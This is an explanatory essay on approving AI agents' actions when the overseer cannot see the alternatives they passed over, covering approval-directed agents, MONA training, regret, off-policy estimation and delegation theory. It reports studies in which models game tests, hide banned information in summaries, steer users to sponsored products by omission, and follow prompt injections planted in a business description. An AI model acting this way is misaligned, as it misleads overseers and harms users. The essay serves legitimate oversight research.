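# Approving an AI agent's action without seeing the alternatives

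## From checking an answer to approving an action

An AI agent is a computer system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps and uses tools to do things like run commands, edit files, send messages and spend money. Some of those steps can do damage, so developers often make the agent ask for permission before taking them. The overseer is the person or system that approves the proposed action, rejects it or ranks it against others. An action here is anything the agent would do in the world once it had approval, from a single command to a whole plan.

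The overseer usually sees the proposal and little of what the agent could have done instead. For example, *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI supervisor that watches another agent work in a simulated back office. Before each irreversible step, the supervisor receives the task, a list of the tools, a record of the run so far and the pending action. It can let the agent proceed or, once per run, substitute a different action. The prompt has no field for options the agent passed over, so the supervisor can weigh them only by working them out from the list of tools.

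An overseer who only has to keep the agent from doing harm may be able to do that by examining the proposed action closely. To make sure that the agent chose well, the overseer also has to know what the alternatives were.

### Oversight of answers

Researchers have paid more attention to the related problem of checking whether an AI system's answer to a question is correct. Much of the work on scalable oversight, which aims to let weaker but trustworthy people or systems supervise stronger ones, studies this problem. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used nine sets of questions, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. Each question had two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and a language model, often a weaker one, acted as judge. In some conditions, the judge first read a stronger model's argument for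 one answer, or two stronger models' arguments for opposite answers. The researchers counted how often the judge picked the answer marked correct in the dataset.

That label makes the research much easier. Researchers know what counts as success before the experiment begins, and they don't have to find out what would have happened in the world if the judge had chosen differently. They can also put the same question to judges under many conditions; Kenton and colleagues generated about 5 million model outputs. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) scores oversight methods by how strongly they favour truth-telling over deception, which also requires someone to know the truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still focuses on rewards for a stronger model's answers, and Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating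 Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, observe that existing approaches focus mainly on single-turn settings rather than sequences of actions.

Someone approving an action has to judge whether the agent should take it, with no reference answer to check against. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this change in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. With older systems, the overseer checked a single output, such as a risk score, for correctness. The user of an agent has to give permission during the run, assess what the agent has selected and foresee the consequences, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can review it. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

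### Christiano's approval-directed agent

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, a text that goes back to 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an agent, Arthur, that estimates how its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each action if he considered it at length. Christiano supposes that a system can answer questions in ordinary language. For each action, the system estimates how good Hugh would say it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur loops over all the actions and takes the one with the highest expected rating. In a later restatement, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent maximises V(a), which measures how good the operator would judge action a to be after reflecting on it.

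The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee many agents without rating each action, and the definition can grant him more time and help than he really has. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome. A goal-directed chess program would play a winning move even if Hugh could not see the point of it after long thought, but Arthur would pass it over because he plays the move that Hugh would think good. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by whichever of the two is less able. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur behaves listlessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal works against its users and has reason to conceal the problem. Christiano concedes that an agent which maximises approval might also find actions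 that Hugh would rate highly only because he misunderstands them.

Arthur's choice then depends on how Hugh uses the scale. Suppose Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that, as far as he can tell, has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will hold. If the only alternative is to stay put, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives, even though a collapse would be far worse than a delay. Christiano proposes that Hugh judge by what was best given the risk Arthur faced, and that the ratings reflect how good or bad the possible outcomes are.

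These ways of rating also differ in how much Hugh must know. He needs to know about all the other actions before he can award a 1 for "best". He can rate an action by the value of its own outcomes without looking at the others, because Arthur's loop compares the actions. An overseer who sees only the winner of such a loop has to trust that it left no actions out.

### Approval as a training signal

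Developers now also use ratings of this kind to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn high rewards. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), language-model agents are commonly trained with both outcome rewards, given for how the task ended, and process rewards, given for steps along the way. Even when an overseer grades each step, ordinary training adds up the rewards over the whole run. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step because it makes later rewards easier to get, in a way the overseer never understood.

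Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, devised a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step the agent learns to maximise only

r(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where s is the current situation, r_I is the immediate reward for action a, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. Later rewards do not enter. The overseer has to form the estimate by foresight, and may use forecasts or even a whole research project to do so, but must not look at what the action actually led to.

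The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward went up, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on those tests. In another setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. It hid the nationality in the wording after ordinary training but not after MONA training. In the third, a grid world, an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice, but a fully myopic agent did not learn to do so. These results depend on keeping outcomes out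 of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues rated the loan summaries by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring its decision, the model being trained again hid the nationality in its summaries.

MONA does not prevent bad behaviour that fits into a single step, such as code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. It also gives up good strategies whose benefits the overseer cannot see, so the researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones.

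If every passable action earns the same approval, the approval does not steer an agent towards the good ones. Daniel Filan, host of the AXRP podcast, raised this problem when David Lindner, a co-author, explained the test-writing experiment to him. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are also correct, so a rater who checks only correctness would score them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner agreed that the scores would be similar, but said that training would then not push the model towards trivial tests either. He thought that the language model that rated the tests had in practice also favoured more comprehensive ones, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. A result in *Agentic In-Context Learning* shows the problem in general form. If the step rewards are equal for an action that is best for the final outcome and one that is not, an agent that maximises those rewards may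 take either.

### Acceptable, better than a baseline, best

Suppose a firm asks an agent to cut its computing bill. The agent proposes plan A, which would save $50,000 a year, but doesn't mention plan B, which would save $100,000.

The option set, S, contains every action open to the agent at that moment, whether or not anyone has thought of it. It includes plan B, doing nothing, and many other actions. Plan B is a forgone option, meaning one in S that the agent did not take. The value v(a) is how good action a is for the overseer, and u(a) is how strongly the agent leans towards it. If only savings matter, v(A) = 50, v(B) = 100 and doing nothing is worth 0. We assume that nothing in S is better for the overseer than plan B. The agent may have left plan B out because u(A) is higher than u(B), or because its search never reached plan B, but the overseer sees the same proposal in both cases.

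A "yes" to plan A can make any of three claims:

- **Acceptable.** The action reaches some minimum value t, the bar: v(a) ≥ t. This is a claim about one action. With a bar of 30, plan A passes.
- **Better than a baseline.** The action beats a stated alternative b: v(a) > v(b). This is a claim about two actions. Overman and Bayati use a cautious default as the baseline, such as deferring or doing nothing, while in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) the reference point is an adviser who proposes alternatives. Plan A beats doing nothing.
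- **Best.** No option is better: v(a) ≥ v(x) for every x in S. This is a claim about the whole set, and plan A fails it.

Only "best" requires knowledge of every forgone alternative. Suppose plan B, and anything else that would have beaten plan A, would save 20 instead. Plan A would still clear the bar and beat doing nothing, but it would now be the best option. The overseer could not tell the two cases apart by studying the proposal and the baseline, because both would look exactly as before.

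An overseer can sometimes know that a plan is the best without seeing the others. If the firm's entire bill were 50, the overseer could call plan A the best because no plan can save more than the firm spends. But this limit is still knowledge about every forgone option, and limits are rarely this tight. The value v(a) must also include only the consequences of a itself. If an overseer counts the lost chance of saving 100 as a cost of plan A, "acceptable" comes to mean "best".

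Regret measures how far a choice falls short:

regret(a) = max over x in S of v(x), minus v(a).

Plan A has a regret of 50. An overseer who approves an action as best claims that its regret is zero, but one who approves it as acceptable sets no limit on its regret. If some plan in S saved 1,000, plan A would have a regret of 950 and still clear a bar of 30. Whether an overseer should settle for a good-enough action, a policy known as satisficing, is a separate question.

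### Questions that ask for the best

The same problem arises when checking answers, because "What is the best action?" is itself a question, and its answer is as hard to check as the action is to approve. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example "Where should I go on vacation?" Someone who sees only the answer "Alaska" cannot tell whether a better one exists. They also mention Go, where only a player of roughly equal strength can judge a program's answer to "What is the best move?" by looking at the move. Their method starts from "a question or proposed action" and has two AI systems argue before a human judge. They left agents that act step by step to future work.

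On the other hand, someone who approves an action often claims very little. Whether an agent may read a particular file can be as self-contained a question as whether 91 is prime. Another question that Irving and colleagues use, "Should we interview Eve?", may or may not depend on the alternatives. Eve's record is enough to answer it if the firm interviews everyone suitable, but the other applicants also matter if only one interview slot is left.

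So the relevant distinction is between claims about a given option and claims about a whole set of options, and both kinds occur among answers and among actions. The experiments on question answering have the advantage of a closed set. In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge sees both candidate answers, so no option is hidden even when the question asks for the best one. An agent's set of options is open-ended. As Mitchell and colleagues note, developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, and nobody can list all the sequences of actions that might result.

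### What actions add

An answer does little until someone relies on it, so a second reader can check it first. An action has consequences as soon as the agent takes it. Mitchell and colleagues mention deleted files, exposed private data and unauthorised payments, and later review cannot undo some of these. An irreversible action can also rule out alternatives. If plan A commits the firm to a three-year contract with one supplier, the firm may be unable to switch to plan B even if someone later finds it.

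Taking an action also produces evidence about that action but not about the alternatives. A year after the firm adopts plan A, its accounts show a saving of 50. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) points out that a successful run does not establish whether another action could have achieved the same result at lower cost. The firm sees v(A) but never v(B), so it cannot calculate its regret from its own records.

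In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured the outcomes of the alternatives in simulated tasks. They replayed an agent's run to a chosen point and then carried out each available option from there: let the agent continue, hand over to an expert, or quit. They could then compute regret, the result of the best option minus the result of the chosen one. On a suite of simulated household tasks, a monitor that acted on the predicted risk of failure had an average regret of 0.506, against 0.110 for a controller trained on the outcomes of the alternatives. The risk score predicted failure fairly well, but it described only what would happen if the agent continued. Among the cases with a score above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the score did not distinguish between them. In a further test, the researchers changed only the monitor's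 prediction target, from failure to the value of handing over, and regret fell from 0.513 to 0.094. These experiments required an environment that could restart from the same point and a set of three options, and the firm with the computing bill has neither.

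## What the overseer cannot know about the options passed over

When the firm approves plan A, it has no list of the other plans. Even with a list, it might not know what each plan was worth. Even with good estimates, it would never see how the rejected plans would have turned out. More searching fills out the list, and sharing the agent's knowledge improves the estimates, but only trying some of the alternatives produces evidence about their outcomes.

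### The options are not listed

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. If an agent takes 20 steps and has 10 choices at each, it has 10^20 possible plans. A program that checked a million plans a second would need about 3 million years to check them all. Ten choices is a low estimate for an agent that can type any command.

The overseer can sometimes avoid evaluating all 10^20 plans. If a plan's value is the sum of the values of its steps, then the best choice at each step gives the best plan, and finding it takes only 20 × 10 = 200 evaluations. This shortcut fails when steps interact. For example, moving the firm's data to cheaper storage may save money only if the firm also moves the programs that read the data. Anyone who calls a plan the best needs some reason for dismissing the rest, even though most of them are useless and a competent agent never looks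 at them.

The agent may have withheld plan B, never generated it, or considered it and misjudged it, expecting it to save 40 instead of 100. The firm receives the same request in all three cases.

The remedy depends on why the overseer did not see plan B. If the agent withheld it, an accurate record of the agent's search would reveal the omission. If the agent misjudged it, the record would show plan B with the wrong figure, and the firm would need a better estimate. If the agent never generated it, even a fully honest agent could not report it, and someone would have to look for other options, for example by sampling them from another source. An agent that leans towards plan A can also stop searching once it finds that plan, then truthfully report that it knew of nothing better. A rule against withholding options therefore does not guarantee a thorough search.

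### The values are not known

Suppose the overseer has a complete list of the options. On Arbital, Christiano imagines an AI system that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer can reward the right choice without knowing where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to hold it given what the system knows and how long it has to think.

Suppose the agent's evidence gives an 80% probability that the diamond is in the left-hand box. An overseer who considers the same evidence for as long will also arrive at 80% and approve that box. Now suppose the overseer has seen only a label on the right-hand box that reads "diamond", and the agent knows the label is wrong. An agent that maximises expected approval will pick the right-hand box, even though it is the worse choice, because the overseer believes the label and will approve.

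The agent's choice doesn't get worse when the overseer knows more than the agent does. If the overseer opens both boxes before giving a rating, the agent still expects the left box to earn approval 80% of the time, so it still chooses the left box. Christiano concludes that the overseer needs to know everything the AI system knows, "and nothing more". That is enough because the agent can't act on facts it doesn't have. The overseer also doesn't have to evaluate whole futures, which Christiano thinks would take far more wisdom than people have now.

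The demand is still hard to meet when the agent is more capable than the overseer. The agent's request to open one box need not include anything it knows about the other. Christiano hopes that AI assistants can help the overseer catch up, but he leaves open whether a limited process, such as a week of work with them, would inform a person well enough. Even an overseer who knows as much as the agent can't consider options that neither has thought of. If the diamond is in a third box that neither has noticed, the overseer will reward the agent for choosing the better of two empty boxes.

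An option's value depends on the facts and on the overseer's preferences, which the agent may not know. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair 1 is strong on one feature and weak on comfort, pair 2 is the reverse, and they tie on battery life. A shopping assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two simulated buyers both answer "comfort", and a fixed recommendation program picks pair 2 for both. One buyer cares mostly about comfort, and for her pair 2 is worth 0.801 against 0.530 for pair 1. The other cares mostly about the feature the assistant didn't ask about, and for him pair 2 is worth 0.525 against 0.760 for pair 1. The products, question, answer and recommendation are identical in the two conversations, so an auditor who reads them cannot tell which buyer would have been better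 off with pair 1.

Li then had a language model write such questions under different instructions, while a separate recommender, which was not told which product had a sponsor, made the choice. With neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of 40 test cases. The rate was also 40% when the question writer was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should remain helpful. It rose to 70% when the question writer was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. Under that instruction, 12 of the 40 choices were worse for the simulated buyer than with neutral questions, and none were better. A language model that checked 20 of these conversations rated every recommendation consistent with the buyer's answer, although five had a regret above 0.05. When it assessed the questions separately, it marked all 20 as one-sided.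 The experiment is small, the preferences are invented, and the harm appeared only when the question writer was explicitly told to omit something, so it does not establish that assistants do this on their own.

An overseer who is unsure of the values can still try to put a limit on regret. Li computed the worst-case regret of each recommendation over all the preferences that would fit the buyer's answer:

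worst-case regret(a) = max over preferences that fit the answer of [value of the best option − value of a].

He certified a recommendation if this number was at most 0.05. Of the 40 recommendations, 34 passed after neutral questions but only 16 after one-sided ones. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of the 40 cases, and after a one-sided question he certified only four of those. The method never certified a bad choice but often could not certify a good one. It also relied on an exact formula for value and a complete list of options (either product, or buying nothing), neither of which the firm with the computing bill has.

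### The outcomes never appear

The firm cannot observe what plan B would have saved. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The effect of a choice is the difference between two outcomes, and only one of them happens.

Researchers get around the problem by estimating averages. If a company has 200 similar offices, it can assign 100 of them at random to plan A and the rest to plan B. No office tries both plans, but the difference between the groups' average results estimates how much better one plan is for a typical office. A firm that makes the decision only once can't make this estimate because it has no second group to compare.

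An agent that makes many similar decisions leaves a log, and the overseer can sometimes use the log to estimate how a different way of choosing would have done. Let x_i be the situation at decision i, a_i the action that the agent took, and v_i the value that resulted. Let μ(a | x) be the probability with which the agent takes action a in situation x, and π(a | x) the probability under the alternative policy. The importance-weighting estimate of the alternative policy's average value over n decisions is

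V̂(π) = (1/n) × Σ_i [π(a_i | x_i) / μ(a_i | x_i)] × v_i.

An outcome gets more weight if the alternative policy would have chosen the action that led to it more often than the agent did. Suppose an agent randomly chooses plan A for 90% of offices and plan B for 10%. In a log of 100 decisions, plan A appears 90 times with an average saving of 50, and plan B appears 10 times with an average saving of 100. To estimate what "always choose plan B" would have achieved, the overseer gives each plan A record a weight of 0/0.9 = 0 and each plan B record a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. The estimate is (1/100) × 10 × 10 × 100 = 100, which is correct.

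The method works because action a appears in the log with probability μ(a | x), and multiplying by π(a | x)/μ(a | x) turns that into π(a | x), its probability under the policy being evaluated. This requires overlap, meaning that μ(a | x) is above zero wherever π(a | x) is. If the agent never chooses plan B, then in an evaluation of always choosing plan B, every record in the log has a weight of zero and the formula returns zero, regardless of what plan B would have saved or lost.

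Very small probabilities also make the estimate unreliable. If the agent chooses plan B 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that a log of 100 decisions contains no example of it. If the log contains exactly one, that example receives a weight of 100 and the estimate depends entirely on it. The problem is far worse for plans with many steps. An agent that chose at random among 10 actions at each of 20 steps would have a 1 in 10^20 chance of following any particular plan, so its log would almost certainly contain no run of a given alternative.

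Real agents often provide little overlap. One that always takes the action it rates highest gives every other action a probability of zero. Overseers also reduce the data, because a rejected action never runs and they don't find out whether they were right to reject it. Unrecorded reasons for the agent's choices can also bias the estimate. If the agent picked plan B mainly for offices where it had unrecorded evidence that it would work well, the average saving of 100 would be too high an estimate for the other offices.

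Deliberate randomisation solves both problems, but it means sometimes taking an action that looks worse. That may be fine when ordering search results but not when deciding whether to delete a database. A simulator that can restart from the same point, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, avoids this risk if one is available. The overseer could also ask the agent to predict what the other options would have led to, but nobody can check a prediction about an action that never happened, so the agent could misreport.

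### Assistants that steer the user's choice

Several recent experiments test assistants that know the options and have a reason to prefer one that is worse for the user. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. Each model chose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much, and its instructions suggested, but did not require, favouring the sponsoring airlines. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer. Eighteen of the models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

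The models were given both prices, so failure to find the cheaper flight can't explain the result. But Wu and colleagues counted which flight the assistant recommended, and it could recommend one while still mentioning the other. Their second experiment tested omission more directly. The customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and the researchers checked whether the assistant brought up the sponsored alternative. When it did, on average it left out the price in 21% of cases and didn't disclose the sponsorship in 65%. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, so an overseer who looked only for false claims would have found nothing wrong.

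In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the flight experiment with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table of every flight, followed by the cheapest acceptable one, the rate fell to 1.0%. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table lowered it to 2.4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from the user stating what counts as best. That is easy for a flight with two prices but hard for most decisions that people hand to agents. The starting rate is uncertain because it was 47%, 65% or 71% for the same replies, depending on which language model classified them.

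Assistants can leave out information the user needs even when no sponsor is involved. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives an example in which a customer asks which of three vacuum cleaners has a certain feature. Before training on human feedback, Llama-3-8b, a small model, answered that two of them did and that the cheaper of the two cost $302. After the training, it recommended the $268 vacuum, saying it "may meet your requirement", and never said which ones had the feature. This is a single conversation, so it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

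People rarely notice steering of this kind. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an eBook from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those using a chatbot told to persuade them. The researchers then asked people whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had promoted. Average accuracy, counting people who noticed nothing as zero, was 17.9% for the persuading chatbot. It fell to 9.5% when the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, although 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book.

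The eBook study measures whether the chatbot steered people's choices, not whether they regretted them. Because the sponsored titles were chosen at random, they were no worse on average than the others, and people who had talked to the persuading chatbot were about as likely as the other participants to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. But if the sponsored books had been worse, participants would have had little warning from their own impressions.

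### Agents that stop looking

Even an agent with no conflict of interest can miss better options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shop for customers and other agents represent businesses. An assistant searches for businesses, asks them about prices and services, receives proposals and pays for one. Its instructions are to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

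The assistants strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, accepting it 60–100% of the time across the models tested, and they rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first one every time in some conditions. Even the most balanced result, from GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors, was 60% for the first proposal and 13.3% for the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first of several equally good offers does not hurt the customer, though, so these rates alone do not measure regret.

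The researchers' measurements of consumer welfare are relevant to regret. Welfare is the value of the orders that met every requirement, minus the prices paid. When the assistants received the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When the assistants had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them and did no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, whose early proposals the assistant then tends to accept.

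Agents in the same market also misjudged options. When a business put fake instructions in its description, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent it all their payments, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) reports a related habit in a game where players could accept a default option right away or examine the alternatives first. Most of the models accepted the default unexamined more often than people did, although Gemini 1.5 Pro never did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search more carefully.

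A customer who sees only the final order cannot tell whether the assistant compared fifty restaurants or took the first offer. A fuller account of the work helps only if the reader notices what is missing from it. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) asked 10 marketing and sales professionals to find flaws in an AI system's data analyses. The participants knew the system often made mistakes, and they could earn a bonus for finding them. They flagged explicit errors more often than omissions, and nobody named the variables the system should have added to its sales forecast.

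In one task, the system had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. The written explanation described what it had done, but only five of the 10 participants objected. In a second survey, Virk and Liu laid out the analysis as separate steps, and eight of nine people noticed the problem. When the researchers also listed two alternatives for each step, only four of nine noticed it. The alternatives were mostly technical, and people struggled to judge them. On four of the eight tasks, people who saw alternatives found more flaws, but the groups were too small to show whether the alternatives were the reason.

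## Approving or rejecting a single proposal

An overseer who sees one proposal and can only accept or reject it can still have some influence over what the agent leaves out, because the agent can choose its proposal with the overseer's rule in mind. Economists have studied such rules as "delegation" since the 1970s. In one of their models, an overseer who announces the right minimum standard in advance can expect at least half the value of the best available option, whatever the agent prefers.

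### The delegated-choice model

*A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) describes an overseer (economists say "principal") who lets an agent choose a project. The overseer can verify the characteristics of the chosen project but doesn't know which others were available. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) uses almost the same model to study how much the overseer loses by delegating. One of its examples is a regulator reviewing a merger. The companies have looked at many ways to structure the deal, and the regulator sees only the one they propose.

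The model has four steps:

1. The overseer announces which proposals they will accept.
2. The agent draws n options independently from a known distribution and learns v and u for each.
3. The agent proposes one of them.
4. The overseer learns v for that option and accepts it if it satisfies the rule. Otherwise nothing happens, and both sides get zero.

The overseer can't pay the agent, and no option leaves either side worse off than doing nothing. An overseer who fears harmful options can count them as worth zero, since any acceptance threshold above zero rules them out. The benchmark is the expected value of the best of the n options, which is what the overseer would get by examining all of them.

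In this model, the overseer gains nothing from a more elaborate procedure, such as asking for a ranking or a menu and then picking by a fixed formula. An agent that knows the formula will send whatever message leads to the outcome it likes best. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that the overseer can get the same result by listing every outcome the procedure could produce and accepting any single proposal on that list. A menu can therefore help only if the model changes, for example if the overseer gets options from another source.

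### Why a bar secures half of the best value

Suppose the overseer accepts any proposal with v(a) ≥ t. The agent gets nothing from a rejected proposal, so it proposes the option with the highest u among those that pass. If the firm sets t at 60, plan A fails because it saves 50. An agent that has found plan B will then propose it, even though it prefers plan A.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that this is the same as a known gambling problem. A gambler sees n prizes one at a time and must either take each prize or give it up for good. A prophet inequality is a theorem that compares the gambler's expected prize with that of a prophet who sees all the prizes in advance. If the prizes are the agent's options, ordered from the highest u to the lowest, and the gambler takes the first one that reaches the bar, the gambler ends up with the option the agent would have proposed. Samuel-Cahn proved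 in 1984 that, with a suitable bar, the gambler's expected prize is at least half the prophet's. The proof works for any order of the prizes, so the overseer has the same guarantee whatever the agent prefers.

The proof is short. Set the bar at the median of the best option's value, so that at least one option passes with probability ½. Let e_i be the expected excess of option i over the bar, meaning the average of max(v_i − t, 0). The best option can't be worth more than the bar plus all the excesses added together, so

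expected value of the best option ≤ t + Σ_i e_i.

The overseer gets at least t whenever something passes, which contributes ½t. When option i is the only one that passes, the agent has nothing else to propose, and the overseer also gets all of its excess. The other options all fail with probability at least ½, because that is the probability that all n fail. Whether they fail is independent of how good option i is, so these cases contribute at least ½e_i for each option. Altogether,

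overseer's expected value ≥ ½t + ½Σ_i e_i ≥ ½ × expected value of the best option.

If many options share the same value, there may be no bar that at least one option passes exactly half the time. Even then, either the rule "at least t" or the rule "more than t" gives the guarantee.

The proof does not use u. In *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation*, Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) explicitly allow the agent's preferences to depend in any way on the options' values to the overseer, as long as those values are independent of one another. They use a different bar, t, set equal to the total expected excess: Σ_i e_i = t. By the first inequality above, the best option is then worth at most 2t on average. They prove that the overseer gets at least t on average, even from an agent that always proposes the worst option that passes.

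No rule can guarantee more than half in every case. Suppose the firm's agent can always offer plan C, which saves 50. It also checks plan D, which has a 1% chance of saving 5,000 and otherwise saves nothing. The agent prefers plan C. If the firm accepts plan C, the agent always proposes it and the firm saves 50. If the firm rejects plan C, it saves 5,000 in 1% of cases, which is again 50 on average. A firm that could see both plans would save 99.5 on average. Bechtel and Dughmi (2020), in *Delegated Stochastic Probing*, found that accepting some proposals only with a certain probability sometimes helps, but that in some cases the overseer still can't get more than half.

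### When the overseer can expect more than half

Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove two better guarantees for agents whose leanings are unrelated to value. Both guarantees require u and v to be independent, all options to come from the same distribution, and no single value of u or v to have positive probability.

Under these conditions, a plain bar secures the overseer, on average, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, of the best option's value. The overseer sets the bar so that the probability that at least one option passes is also 0.632.

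The share rises towards 0.745 if the overseer can also see u for the proposed option. To be approved, a proposal the agent likes very much then has to be better for the overseer than one it barely likes. In the gambling version, the options with the highest u come first, and a gambler should be choosier early on, while many prizes are still to come. The overseer can also infer from a low u that no option the agent liked more would have passed, because the agent would have proposed it.

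The exact guarantee is 0.745 × (1 − 6/n), where n is the number of options. This is only 0.30 with 10 options, and it doesn't exceed the plain bar's 0.632 until there are 40. An AI agent's leanings are also hard to verify, and an agent has a reason to hide a high u if it knows that this will raise the bar.

Independence is also a strong condition. It might hold for an agent that prefers a particular supplier out of habit, but it fails for an assistant that favours more expensive flights, like most of those Wu and colleagues tested. For that kind of agent, only the guarantee of one half applies.

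### An example with ten options

Suppose the agent finds 10 options, each with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and its preferences among them are unrelated to value. If the overseer sets no minimum value for approval, the agent in effect proposes a random option, worth 0.50 on average. An overseer who saw all 10 and took the best would average 10/11, or about 0.91.

With a bar at t, each option fails with probability t, so all 10 fail with probability t^10. If at least one passes, the agent's favourite among them is equally likely to lie anywhere between t and 1, and its average value is (1 + t)/2. The overseer's expected value is therefore

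(1 − t^10)(1 + t)/2.

Raising the bar improves the proposals that pass but makes it more likely that none will pass. The expression reaches its maximum of about 0.83 at t ≈ 0.725. With that bar, a single yes-or-no decision gives the overseer 91% of what they would get by seeing every option.

The table compares several bars. The last column is for a hostile agent that always proposes the worst option that passes, which makes the expected value t − t^10 + (1 − t^11)/11.

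| Bar | How the overseer chose it | Chance that something passes | Value if the agent is indifferent to v | Value if the agent is hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No bar | 100% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.64 | Total expected excess equals the bar | 99% | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 0.725 | Best for an indifferent agent | 96% | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| 0.905 | Something passes with probability 0.632 | 63% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
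| 0.933 | Median of the best option | 50% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The median bar guarantees one half, but when values are uniform and the agent is indifferent, it does slightly worse than no bar. The median bar protects the overseer against the worst distribution, and the uniform distribution is far from the worst. The 0.64 bar has the same guarantee and loses much less. An overseer who knows the distribution can calculate the best bar.

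The bar matters most when the agent is hostile. With a hostile agent, the overseer gets 0.09 without a bar and 0.77 with a bar of 0.725, which is only slightly less than the overseer gets from an indifferent agent.

### Rejecting a proposal that is better than nothing

With the bar at 0.725, there is about a 4% chance that all 10 options fail. The overseer then gets nothing, even though the best option is worth 0.66 on average. These refusals reduce what the overseer gets by about 0.027 on average, a third of the gap between 0.83 and 0.91. The rest of the gap comes from the agent proposing something other than the best option that passes.

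Once the agent has made a proposal, refusing it is hard to justify. If the proposed option is worth 0.70, the overseer gets 0.70 by accepting and zero by rejecting. Without commitment, the overseer would therefore accept anything better than nothing. An agent that expects this has no reason to meet the bar, so it will propose its favourite from the start, and the overseer's average will fall back to 0.50. The whole improvement from 0.50 to 0.83 depends on the overseer being willing to refuse.

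*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a short note inspired by Armstrong and Vickers's work, has an example where the difference is larger. Project A is always available and is worth 9 to the agent and 10 to the overseer. Project B is available 70% of the time and is worth 7 to the agent and 100 to the overseer. An overseer who accepts either project always gets project A, worth 10. One who accepts only project B gets 70 on average. But 30% of the time, when project B is unavailable, this overseer must reject project A and get nothing. If the agent doubts that the overseer will do this, it will offer project A every time.

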